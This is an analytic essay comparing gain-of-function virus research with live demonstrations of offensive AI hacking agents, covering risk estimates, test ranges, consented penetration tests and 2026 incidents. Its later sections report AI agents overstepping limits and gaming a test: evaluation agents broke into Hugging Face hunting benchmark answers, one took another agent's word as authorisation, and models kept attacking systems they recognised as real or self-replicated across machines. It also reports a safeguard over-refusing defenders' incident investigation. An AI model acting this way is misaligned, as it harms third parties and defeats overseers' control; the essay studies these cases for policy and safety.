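Lipsitch and Inglesby published a rounded range of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. Their article gives the lowest pandemic toll as 2 million deaths, but this looks like an error, since their inputs give 17 million and their final figure fits the larger number. An expected death toll is an average over many hypothetical years, including a very few with enormous tolls and nearly all with no deaths.

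Lipsitch and Inglesby call the calculation illustrative and list reasons its result could be too high or too low. Many flu laboratories have better protection than the standard level, and a strain that spreads among ferrets may not spread among humans. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, so the true accident rate at level 3 is probably higher than 0.2%.

Fouchier replied in January 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, with a calculation for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. He observed that none of the recorded American infections involved a virus, and started from a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He then lowered the estimate to account for each of the laboratory's precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered in the same issue with *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

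| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | His reduction | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10-fold | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 65% | The accident records already include many vaccinated workers, and a vaccine may fail against a new strain |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 80% | Someone has to notice the exposure |
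| Treated workers give off less virus | 100-fold | 5-fold to 8-fold is more realistic |
| Quarantine of exposed workers | 100-fold | No data support the number |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not humans | 2-fold | Fouchier first presented the strain as a danger to humans |

Fouchier concluded that, among the ten people with access to the laboratory, an infection would spread beyond the infected worker far less than once in 33 billion years. That is several times the age of the Earth, which is reason to doubt the method. Multiplying together the reductions in risk from each precaution assumes that the precautions fail independently, but an unnoticed infection would defeat both the drugs and the quarantine. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cite three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because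 they believed it was harmless. The secure laboratory's precautions don't protect people in the laboratory that receives the material. If this kind of mistake had even a one-in-a-million chance of starting an outbreak each year, that risk would be far greater than the one Fouchier calculated.

Fouchier's argument is stronger when he compares the risks from laboratories and nature. Flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years without his experiments, and he knew of no laboratory infection in a decade of similar transmission studies. But his conclusion that the work should resume also depends on a separate claim, that the research reduces the natural danger by more than the danger it adds.

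*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a later, more detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1%. This is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, which gave a similar range for a single laboratory, but millions of times higher than Fouchier's. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including three outbreaks of SARS linked to laboratories.

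### Whether anything safer would have served the same purpose

The H5N1 experiments most resemble a live demonstration in their supporters' claim that proving a contagious strain was possible would persuade sceptics to prepare. Nobody could prove this without making such a strain. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt that the proof persuaded sceptics. At least one prominent sceptic remained unconvinced because ferrets are not people, and governments that took H5N1 seriously had been stockpiling vaccine before the experiments. However, CDC scientists say they sent teams to Cambodia partly because viruses there had mutations identified in the ferret studies. This is evidence that the research influenced decisions, though nobody knows whether it improved them.

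Fouchier's defence also weakens the claimed benefit. If the ferret strain would probably spread poorly in humans, an accident is less dangerous, but the experiment also reveals less about the next human pandemic. The same problem arises when a security researcher calls a demonstration harmless because the target was unusually easy to enter.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, base a fuller ethical case on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the Nazi doctors' trial. The code requires that an experiment's benefits justify its risks and that no other method could produce them. Although the code protects participants, Lipsitch and Galvani think the principle applies even more strongly to research that endangers the public. They calculate that ten laboratories working for ten years would have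 nearly a 20% chance of at least one accidental infection. They also estimate that at least one such infection in ten would spread widely, which implies about a 2% chance of a major outbreak from a programme of modest size.

Lipsitch and Galvani then list safer methods. Scientists can study single proteins outside a complete virus, compare the genes of existing strains, or work with seasonal flu viruses to which most people have some immunity. They can also develop vaccines that protect against many strains, which would help whichever strain caused the next pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani concede that a full understanding of how flu spreads will eventually require intact viruses. They are therefore arguing about which experiments to fund first as well as which are too dangerous.

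US guidance quoted in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* allowed officials to support a risky project only if no equally effective, safer method could "address the same question". In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, the philosopher Nicholas Evans (2018) objects that this is too narrow, because experiments that answer different questions can promote the same values. A vendor could exploit the same gap in a rule for cyber demonstrations by defining its question as whether its agent can get into a particular bank. Only an attack on that bank would answer that question, even though the vendor has many other ways to help make banks safer.

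Michael Selgelid, the bioethicist NIH commissioned to advise on the question during the pause, offers eight principles instead of a prohibition. Four concern the experiment itself: the research question should be important, the expected benefits should outweigh the risks, researchers should choose the least risky of the equally useful methods, and people should be able to control the consequences if something goes wrong. A fifth, justice, concerns whether the risks fall on people who will neither benefit nor be compensated. The other three are that the decision should reflect the public's values, use good evidence, and involve other countries, since a pandemic would cross borders.

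Selgelid treats his eight principles as scales on which a study can do better or worse. A very important experiment could be acceptable even if its risks were hard to control, so his framework does not support the view that some capabilities should never be demonstrated. It does take the decision away from the person who wants to run the experiment. A vendor that breaks into a famous company to win customers would do badly on most of the principles, while a government laboratory that tests an agent on an isolated copy of a power station could do well.

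### How far the comparison with software holds

Some of the biological argument also applies to offensive AI. An accident can harm people who never agreed to the experiment. Morris's worm did this in 1988, as did AI agents that broke out of security evaluations into other companies' systems in July 2026. Also, once someone has published a working method, nobody can take back the copies.

Demonstrations of offensive AI usually risk far less harm than a pandemic virus, which replicates in every person it infects. A break-in at a consultancy's database, for example, does not spread beyond that database. The precautionary view is most convincing for programs that spread by themselves and for agents able to sabotage electricity, water or hospitals. Few of the demonstrations that vendors use for marketing involve either.

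Software makers can repair a flaw once they know about it, sometimes within a day, but people remain vulnerable to a new virus until somebody develops, tests and distributes a vaccine. A security researcher may therefore need to keep a method secret only until most users have the fix, while a virologist might have to do so indefinitely. Some devices, such as routers in the Mirai botnet, never receive a fix. An agent's general skill at breaking into systems is a harder problem because it does not depend on one flaw. Happe and colleagues point out that ordinary coordinated disclosure hardly works for such an agent, since there is no single maker to warn.

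Offensive AI also differs from biological research in cost. Setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, which limits the number of people who could misuse a paper about a virus, but anyone can copy an offensive agent for almost nothing and run it on a rented model. Happe and colleagues conclude that even a modest advance, with no scientific novelty, can be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper. The low cost strengthens the reason for withholding an agent, because many more people could use it, but it also makes secrecy less effective, because many more could build the same thing.

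The value of secrecy depends on how soon others will make the same discovery. Fouchier and Kawaoka obtained their bird flu results at about the same time, so near-simultaneous discovery can happen even in an expensive field. In AI, the leading companies are often only months apart. If a competitor will find a flaw in three months and the maker of the affected system can distribute a fix in two, keeping the flaw secret until then protects nearly everyone, but secrecy does little good if the maker doesn't intend to fix it.

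Governments would also have less leverage over software. The 2026 American policy controls research mainly through federal funding, and according to its text, stopping privately funded work would need further legislation. Most of the strongest AI models come from private companies that do not depend on research grants, so a similar rule for offensive agents would cover university laboratories but not those companies.

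### Dual-use review for offensive agents

In biology, the most worrying dual-use research receives special review. Happe and colleagues want to extend this practice to offensive security. Before publication, a review board would assess how easily a new attacking model or agent could spread to people who would misuse it. Researchers working on a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself would have to test it in isolation and could not publish it openly.

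For other work, Happe and colleagues want conferences to require a structured assessment alongside the methods. Authors would state whether the agent helps defenders more than attackers, what safeguards it has, whether its release is reversible, and how easily readers could use it. This goes further than their general demand for ethical reflection, because reviewers could compare the answers with the code. Such an assessment would have caught few of the dangers of H5N1 research, which came from the laboratory work as well as the paper, but an agent's main danger often comes from its release.

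Happe and colleagues describe a problem that a review before publication cannot solve. An agent's scaffold is the program that gives its model tools and instructions. Suppose a board approves a scaffold because the model inside it is too weak to do much damage and stays within its safeguards. A year later a user installs a far stronger model that gets around them, and the system is now dangerous even though the published code hasn't changed. A stored virus can mutate only if someone grows it, whereas an old scaffold becomes more capable every time a company releases a better model. Reviewers would have to judge the scaffold with future models in mind, and they would often guess wrong.

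Overcautious rules also do harm. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than forty countries on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added "intrusion software" to its list. Security researchers protested that the wording would restrict ordinary work, such as telling a foreign company about a flaw in its product. The United States declined to implement the rule as first written, and governments later narrowed it. Happe and colleagues therefore want security researchers to help draft any future controls, and want those controls to exempt research explicitly. Criminals would ignore the controls anyway, so a badly written rule could slow defenders without affecting attackers much.

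### Demonstrating a gap in DNA screening without making anything

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, suggests that researchers can prove a safeguard has a gap without creating the dangerous object. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to check whether an order resembles the genes of known toxins or pathogens. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues asked whether AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software would no longer recognise them.

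Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, used AI design tools to generate tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs failed to flag many of the variants. Before publishing, the team warned DNA companies and biosecurity officials in confidence and worked with the makers of the screening software on an update. After the update, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work.

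Because nobody made any of the proteins, the study could prove that the screening had a gap but not that a variant that got through would be harmful. The companies acted without that further proof. Mozilla likewise fixed flaws in Firefox without first building exploits for them. In both cases the people receiving the warning could check it themselves and had a reason to take it seriously, which is not true of every system owner.

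Wittmann and colleagues also dealt with the difficulty that had troubled the H5N1 board in 2012. They published the findings but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that controls access. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it is, and applicants must show who they are and why they need it. The arrangement depends on the organisation judging applicants well and keeping the files secure for years. Still, it gives other scientists a way to check the work, which they would not have if Microsoft had kept all the material to itself.

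Warning the companies first was effective partly because relatively few companies make or use this software. A warning could not protect against a supplier that does not screen its orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the latest American screening rules apply only to federally funded science.

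### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic applied a version of the precautionary view to an entire AI model. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, and it limited access to certain organisations, including Mozilla, instead of selling the model to everyone. The strictest form of the view would have required more restriction, because Anthropic still publicised what the model could do and let outsiders use it on real software.

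Under this approach, often called structured access, the company keeps the model on its own computers, where it can check who the users are, record what they do and cut them off. Happe and colleagues generally favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because defenders can inspect and use them freely. But for models with offensive abilities, they recommend structured access and thorough identity checks, while warning that criminals have repeatedly got around such protections.

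Anthropic's restriction gained little time. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Happe and colleagues describe as having comparable capabilities, and the security company XBOW advertised it as "Mythos-Like Hacking, Open To All". Even a few weeks can be useful, though, as Mozilla's large batch of Firefox fixes that April shows. A head start helps an organisation with engineers ready to use it much more than a hospital that takes months to install an update.

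The main objection to this kind of secrecy is that whoever holds the capability decides who gets protected. An organisation with access can find and repair flaws in its systems before attackers have a similar tool, while its competitors and most of the world's public services have to wait. Happe and colleagues note that American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, so decisions in two countries affect everyone else's security. Governments can also interfere, as the White House did when it opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use Mythos Preview. Happe and colleagues mention an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate as one alternative, but think present rivalries make it unlikely.

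Refusals meant as a precaution can harm defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's Claude Opus to investigate. The model's safeguards against cyber misuse treated the victim like a possible attacker and blocked the work, so the investigators turned to an open-weight model.

Wittmann and colleagues partly avoided the objection by letting an outside organisation decide who could see their data. An AI company could do the same with a restricted model, or at least publish its criteria for access and let rejected applicants appeal. Starting with the makers of widely used software would also be fairer, since their fixes protect everyone who installs them. Giving early access to a company that would use it only to secure its own network is harder to defend.

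## Whether a live target proves more than a test range

People who break into real systems to make a point can argue that nothing else would convince anyone. A sceptic can dismiss a success on a test range by saying that the agent beat a network imagined by the range's builders, and that real companies are different. If the sceptic is right, a rule against uninvited testing keeps the public from learning something important. The public loses much less under that rule if a range, or a live test with the owner's consent, proves nearly as much.

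### What test ranges leave out

Fang and colleagues' website tests in 2024 suggested that results on practice systems can be a poor guide to results on real ones. In a larger trial, 19 models attacked 300 controlled servers with success rates of up to 69.3%. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) cautions against treating that number as a real-world breach rate.

When a model first finished The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI pointed out that the range had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. The exercise also began with the attacker already inside the network. For these reasons, AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research institute RAND, also calls for tests with active defenders.

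Zero Energy, the range that two OpenAI models took over in November, partly reproduced the conditions of a real company's network. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and included software that watches each machine for signs of attack. Zorz lists the differences that remain. The right-hand column below gives a judgement of their effect, which nobody has measured.

| Difference from a real company | Probable effect on the agent's task |
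|---|---|
| Nobody responded to alerts | Easier |
| One built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation | Easier |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Slightly easier |
| A configuration mistake gave the models a head start | Easier |
| No employees to reuse passwords or fall for a trick | Harder |
| No neglected old machines | Harder |
| No cloud services | Unclear |

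Some of what the test range left out could have helped the models. In a real company an agent would run more risk of discovery, but it might also find an easier way in, as CodeWall's agent did at McKinsey through a decades-old type of flaw. Zorz adds that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results. However, the models only had to obtain one administrator's credential, which does not show that they could have gone on to steal data or stop a business from working.

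The advantage of a test range over a live target is that researchers can repeat the same test. AISI could tell the strong models from a weaker one because each model made repeated attempts on the same network. The owner of a live system normally repairs the flaw after the first successful attack, so nobody can repeat the test.

The Zero Energy result also persuaded an important audience without harming anyone. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that he had expected the range to hold for much longer, and according to Constantin, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. But the NCSC was easy to persuade because it had helped review the range's design and already took the threat seriously. A company director who has never heard of AISI may need a demonstration on a system more like their own company's.

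### Palisade's self-replication study

For some capabilities, a range is the only defensible place to test. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether a model could break into a machine, install a working copy of an AI model there and have the copy attack the next machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Of two smaller open-weight Qwen models, one also succeeded in 33% of attempts and the other in 6% to 19%. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that Anthropic's best result had risen from 6% within 12 months, and OpenAI's from zero.

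The trend is more informative than the 81%, because Palisade deliberately made the machines insecure, told the models to replicate and gave them suitable tools. The commercial models installed copies of Qwen, whose files anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves. To copy itself, a Claude model would first have to obtain its own files from Anthropic, and the study did not test whether it could.

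Experts interviewed by Live Science also doubted that the copying would go unnoticed. One said the copied model was about 119 gigabytes, and moving that much data across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Palisade's test therefore supports the claim that current models can carry out the whole sequence, but gives little idea of how far the copies would spread if people were trying to stop them.

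A live test could answer that question only by releasing a program that spreads, as Robert Morris did in 1988. One owner's consent would not cover the other machines the program might reach. A monitored test range with human defenders would provide most of the missing evidence without putting those machines at risk.

### Real products in a laboratory

Testers can also attack real products on their own premises, so that the test isn't limited to flaws its builders thought of. The security laboratory Irregular does this with FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.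 The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium".

The successful attacks involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Irregular saw none succeed against a fully hardened target. But in OpenAI's assessment, the same model wrote a working exploit for the hardened core of an operating system within 12 hours. A model's failure in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

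This kind of test answers the complaint that range builders plant the flaws. But testers need a live network to see how a product behaves after a company's staff have misconfigured it and connected it to the company's other systems.

### The ARTEMIS study

The most informative consented live test of AI agents so far took place on the computer science networks of a large research university. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten paid professionals and several AI agents to find security flaws in these networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, seven of which were reachable from the public internet. Each professional actively tested for at most ten hours, and the comparison counted only the first ten hours of work by agents that ran longer.

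Lin and colleagues took more precautions than most uninvited testers could. The university's disclosure policy protected the testers and ruled out excessively disruptive actions, and an ethics board approved the study. While an agent ran, a researcher watched everything it did and someone from the university's IT department watched the network. The team could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. No tester, human or AI, went out of scope or did anything unsafe. The university fixed every flaw before the results came out.

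The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, splits a job among many smaller agents and checks their findings before submitting them. One version used only OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models from several companies. Scores combined the technical difficulty and severity of each valid finding. The table shows some of the 15 ranked testers.

| Rank | Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
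|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS had nine valid findings and beat nine of the ten professionals. Its main weakness was false reports. It sometimes reported a successful login when the website had only sent it back to the login page. Eight of the professionals submitted nothing invalid. ARTEMIS also missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, because it struggled with a graphical interface. Three other agents found nothing, two because their models refused the task and one because it stalled early.

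The study's headline comparison makes the cost advantage look larger than it is. The version that finished second cost $59 an hour, about what a professional charges, and the $18-an-hour version finished seventh.

The study offers one good piece of evidence for live testing. On Cybench, a standard set of short hacking puzzles, ARTEMIS and the simpler agent CyAgent performed almost equally well with GPT-5, solving 48.6% and 45.9%. On the live network, they scored 53.2 and 19.4. The puzzles had not revealed a large difference in how well the agents could organise a long job. However, a test range is much more complex than a puzzle, and one with many connected machines might have revealed the same difference. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review of 111 studies in which agents tended to lose track of passwords and routes between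 the stages of an attack. Any network with several stages can expose that weakness, whether or not a real business depends on the network.

The live network also lacked a realistic defence, which is what sceptics most often find missing from test ranges. The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the small number of testers and the short duration, since most professional tests last one or two weeks.

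Testers who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost points. This makes sense as a measure of skill, but it rewards testers for going further into a live system than the owner needs. A study that reused this design could limit intrusion by giving full credit for confirming a flaw and measuring exploitation on a copy of the system.

### Consented tests in 2026

No consented live comparison published in 2026 appears to be larger than the ARTEMIS study, although governments and companies have run several related tests. In one, led by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, nine British government organisations spent a month using frontier models to search their public code. They produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model costs and fixed all the critical ones. Existing protections already covered some of the others. The Centre argues that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding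 of real use. Its trial supports that, because staff had to check the findings against what each department ran. But the trial involved reading code, not breaking into live services, so it does not show that any intrusion, invited or not, was necessary.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sent testers into live networks with permission. In August its red teams gained extensive control at two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the first intrusion (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). CISA drew lessons from the two exercises for many other organisations (Geller, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, 2026). The exercises measured the organisations' defences more than the attackers' skill, but they provided evidence of how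 real defenders react, which test ranges have so far left out.

Private tests are probably becoming more common. Lagonsin (2026), in *Picus launches autonomous penetration testing with controls*, describes a product launched in November that lets a company run multi-step attacks on its own production systems. The company can limit the scope of the attacks, restrict destructive actions and stop the attacks with a kill switch. Some customers can also leave the whole test to AI agents. Companies seldom publish the results of tests on themselves, so more private testing may add little to public knowledge unless vendors persuade customers to share anonymous totals.

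### A worked example on the strength of evidence

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a sceptic gives a 50% chance to a vendor's claim that its agent can break into well-defended companies without human help. The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The sceptic updates by multiplying the odds by that strength:

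new odds = old odds × strength

A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. Evidence of strength 3 multiplies those odds by 3, giving 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. The table applies the same rule to three kinds of test, and to a more doubtful sceptic who starts at 10%.

| Evidence | Assumed strength | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a test range | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| Success in a consented live test | 8 | 89% | 47% |
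| Success in an unconsented live test | 9 | 90% | 50% |

For the first sceptic, moving from a range to a live system adds 14 percentage points, and dropping consent adds one more. For the second, dropping consent adds three points, which is the most it can add from any starting belief with strengths of 8 and 9. A gain of one or three points matters only if someone's decision depends on it, and getting it requires an intrusion.

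The result depends on the two live tests being almost equally strong. If defenders let the agent through in the consented test, as they partly did at the university, that test's strength might be only 4. It would then bring the first sceptic to 80%, and the unconsented test would bring them ten points higher. Alternatively, an unconsented test with a strength of 30 would bring the same sceptic to 97%, eight points higher than the original consented test would.

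The unconsented test could also be the weaker evidence. In a consented test, the owner can confirm what the agent reached and has agreed to cooperate. After an uninvited one, outsiders may have only the tester's account and a cautious statement from the owner's lawyers. McKinsey's side, for example, disputed part of CodeWall's list. If that uncertainty reduced the strength of the unconsented test to 5, the test would bring the sceptic to 83%, less than the consented test would.

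All these numbers concern a general claim about what an agent can do. If the claim is that one hospital has a dangerous flaw, testing that hospital's system could provide much stronger evidence than any test elsewhere.

### Forewarned defenders and unannounced tests

The most serious objection to treating tests with consent as nearly equal to tests without it is that consenting targets may be better defended. Organisations that invite testers probably care more about security than those that refuse, and their staff may install overdue fixes or watch the network more closely once they know a test is coming.

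A successful attack on a well-defended volunteer is stronger evidence that an agent is dangerous, so a vendor that wants to prove this should welcome a well-prepared one. A failed attack is hard to interpret, since the agent might still have broken into an ordinary company. That volunteers are unusually well defended is therefore a stronger objection to citing failed tests as evidence that the public is safe.

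An organisation's leaders can avoid forewarning their defenders by authorising a test in secret. A few senior people agree on the limits, the dates and the conditions for stopping. The security staff then react as they would to a real intruder, while someone who knows about the test can stop them from calling the police or shutting down an important service. The EU requires its largest financial firms to undergo simulated attacks of this kind, which a small control team inside the firm keeps secret.

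For an AI agent, the organisers could keep the two live monitors from the ARTEMIS study but change one rule, so that the monitor on the owner's side steps in only to prevent harm and leaves the defenders free to block the agent. This test would have the owner's consent and would measure both whether the agent can get in and whether anyone notices.

Unannounced tests also have drawbacks. Security staff may work through the night on an emergency they don't know is simulated, and a real attack could begin while they are busy with it. The organisations tested may still be unusually careful ones, because their leaders agreed to the test. Only a body that can order tests, such as a financial regulator, can include reluctant organisations.

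### What one break-in shows about other organisations

An uninvited break-in can prove that one system had an exploitable flaw on one day. CodeWall's entry into Lilli was good evidence about Lilli but much weaker evidence about how often the agent would succeed elsewhere. To estimate that, readers would need to know how many other systems it had tried.

As a second illustration, suppose an agent would break into half of all well-defended companies if a vendor's claim were true, but only 5% if it were false. A success against one company chosen in advance has a strength of 10 and should raise a sceptic's confidence in the claim from 50% to 91%. But suppose the vendor quietly tries 50 companies and publishes only its best result. Even an agent with a 5% success rate has about a 92% chance of at least one success, so the published break-in has a strength of only about 1.1 and should raise the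 sceptic's confidence only to 52%. At the $20 an attempt that CodeWall's founder quoted for McKinsey, the 50 attempts would cost $1,000.

Researchers in every field publish failures less often than successes, but those who test systems without permission have an extra reason not to report them. Even a failed attempt can be an offence in Britain, so reporting one might mean admitting to a crime. Testers with permission can report failures without that risk. Lin and colleagues named the agents that found nothing, and AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy.

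A tester who enters a live system uninvited may also not know who has been there before. An agent might succeed because a criminal had already broken into the network, and the tester could mistake the criminal's work for the agent's. RAND observed one AI model saving time and money by building on the progress a different model had made against the same target. On a test range, the operator can reset the machines between runs.

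Real crimes already provide some of the evidence that demonstrators say is missing. Unit 42, a team of security investigators, found that AI agents helped an attacker break into a company in under ten hours, compressing weeks of work into a day (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*). Martin notes that in the summer's accidental intrusions during security evaluations, most of the models got in by basic means. Such cases are a biased sample, since investigators hear mostly about attacks that succeeded or were noticed. But they involve real users and untidy networks, and researchers can study them without breaking into another company.

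## Whether an autonomous agent can be kept within agreed limits

Every defence of a live demonstration assumes that the tester controls which systems the agent acts on. A disclosure policy lists the systems a tester may test, Dutch prosecutors ask whether the tester did more than necessary, and the ARTEMIS team agreed a scope with the university. These limits protect people only if the agent keeps to them. In the summer of 2026, agents under test at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI acted against real organisations, although nobody had asked them to attack anything outside the test.

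### Internet access left open by mistake

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs reached the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents, each with a different victim.

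All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a fictional company's machine to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security laboratory that supplied the test environments. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

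| Model | What it reached | What it did once the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's credentials, and a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 outside systems, which ran a malicious package it had published, and further systems of a security company that owned one of them | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was still in a simulation |
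| An internal research model (one run) | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 treated the real company as part of the exercise in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 reasoned similarly. It wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then took the 2026 date on its machines as a sign that the setting was staged. When automated scanners began to install the package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

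The security company was a bystander. It routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, and the model had no information that the company existed. A list of permitted targets would not have prevented this harm by itself, because the agent left a package in a public place and the company found it there.

By the time Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A vendor that sends an agent into a stranger's network and hears no complaint therefore has little reason to conclude that the agent stayed within agreed limits.

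The operator's own records are a better source, but only if someone searches them thoroughly. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out. The wider search, which few start-ups could afford, found no other case as serious as the four.

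### Isolation that failed

OpenAI's case was larger. In July it was running several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a very difficult test of how well models can exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but the isolation failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of what followed.

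The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

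The agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Some agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed, wrongly, that OpenAI's marking would also check how they had found it. A tester who expects an agent to stop once it has proved the point assumes that they both agree on what counts as proof.

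Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another noted that attacking a third party was "potentially outside intended scope" but continued. A third hesitated over harming real infrastructure until another agent told it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. This is especially troubling for anyone who relies on agreed limits, because permission to test is supposed to come from the owner, through the tester, but this agent accepted it from another agent with no authority to give it.

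OpenAI had warnings before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access, and in early July the agents' activity caused an outage on an internal service. The tests resumed after security staff made repairs, but the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the earlier observations. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many other settings. It calculates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

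Accounts differ on who noticed the attack first. OpenAI reports that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In both versions, the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers more than a week before OpenAI knew.

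The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state also claims OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, in some cases accessing employees' names, birth dates and addresses. These are one side's allegations, and a "loss of control" could be anything from a trivial lapse to a serious break-in. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

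### Internet access given on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No barrier failed, because AISI's staff had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

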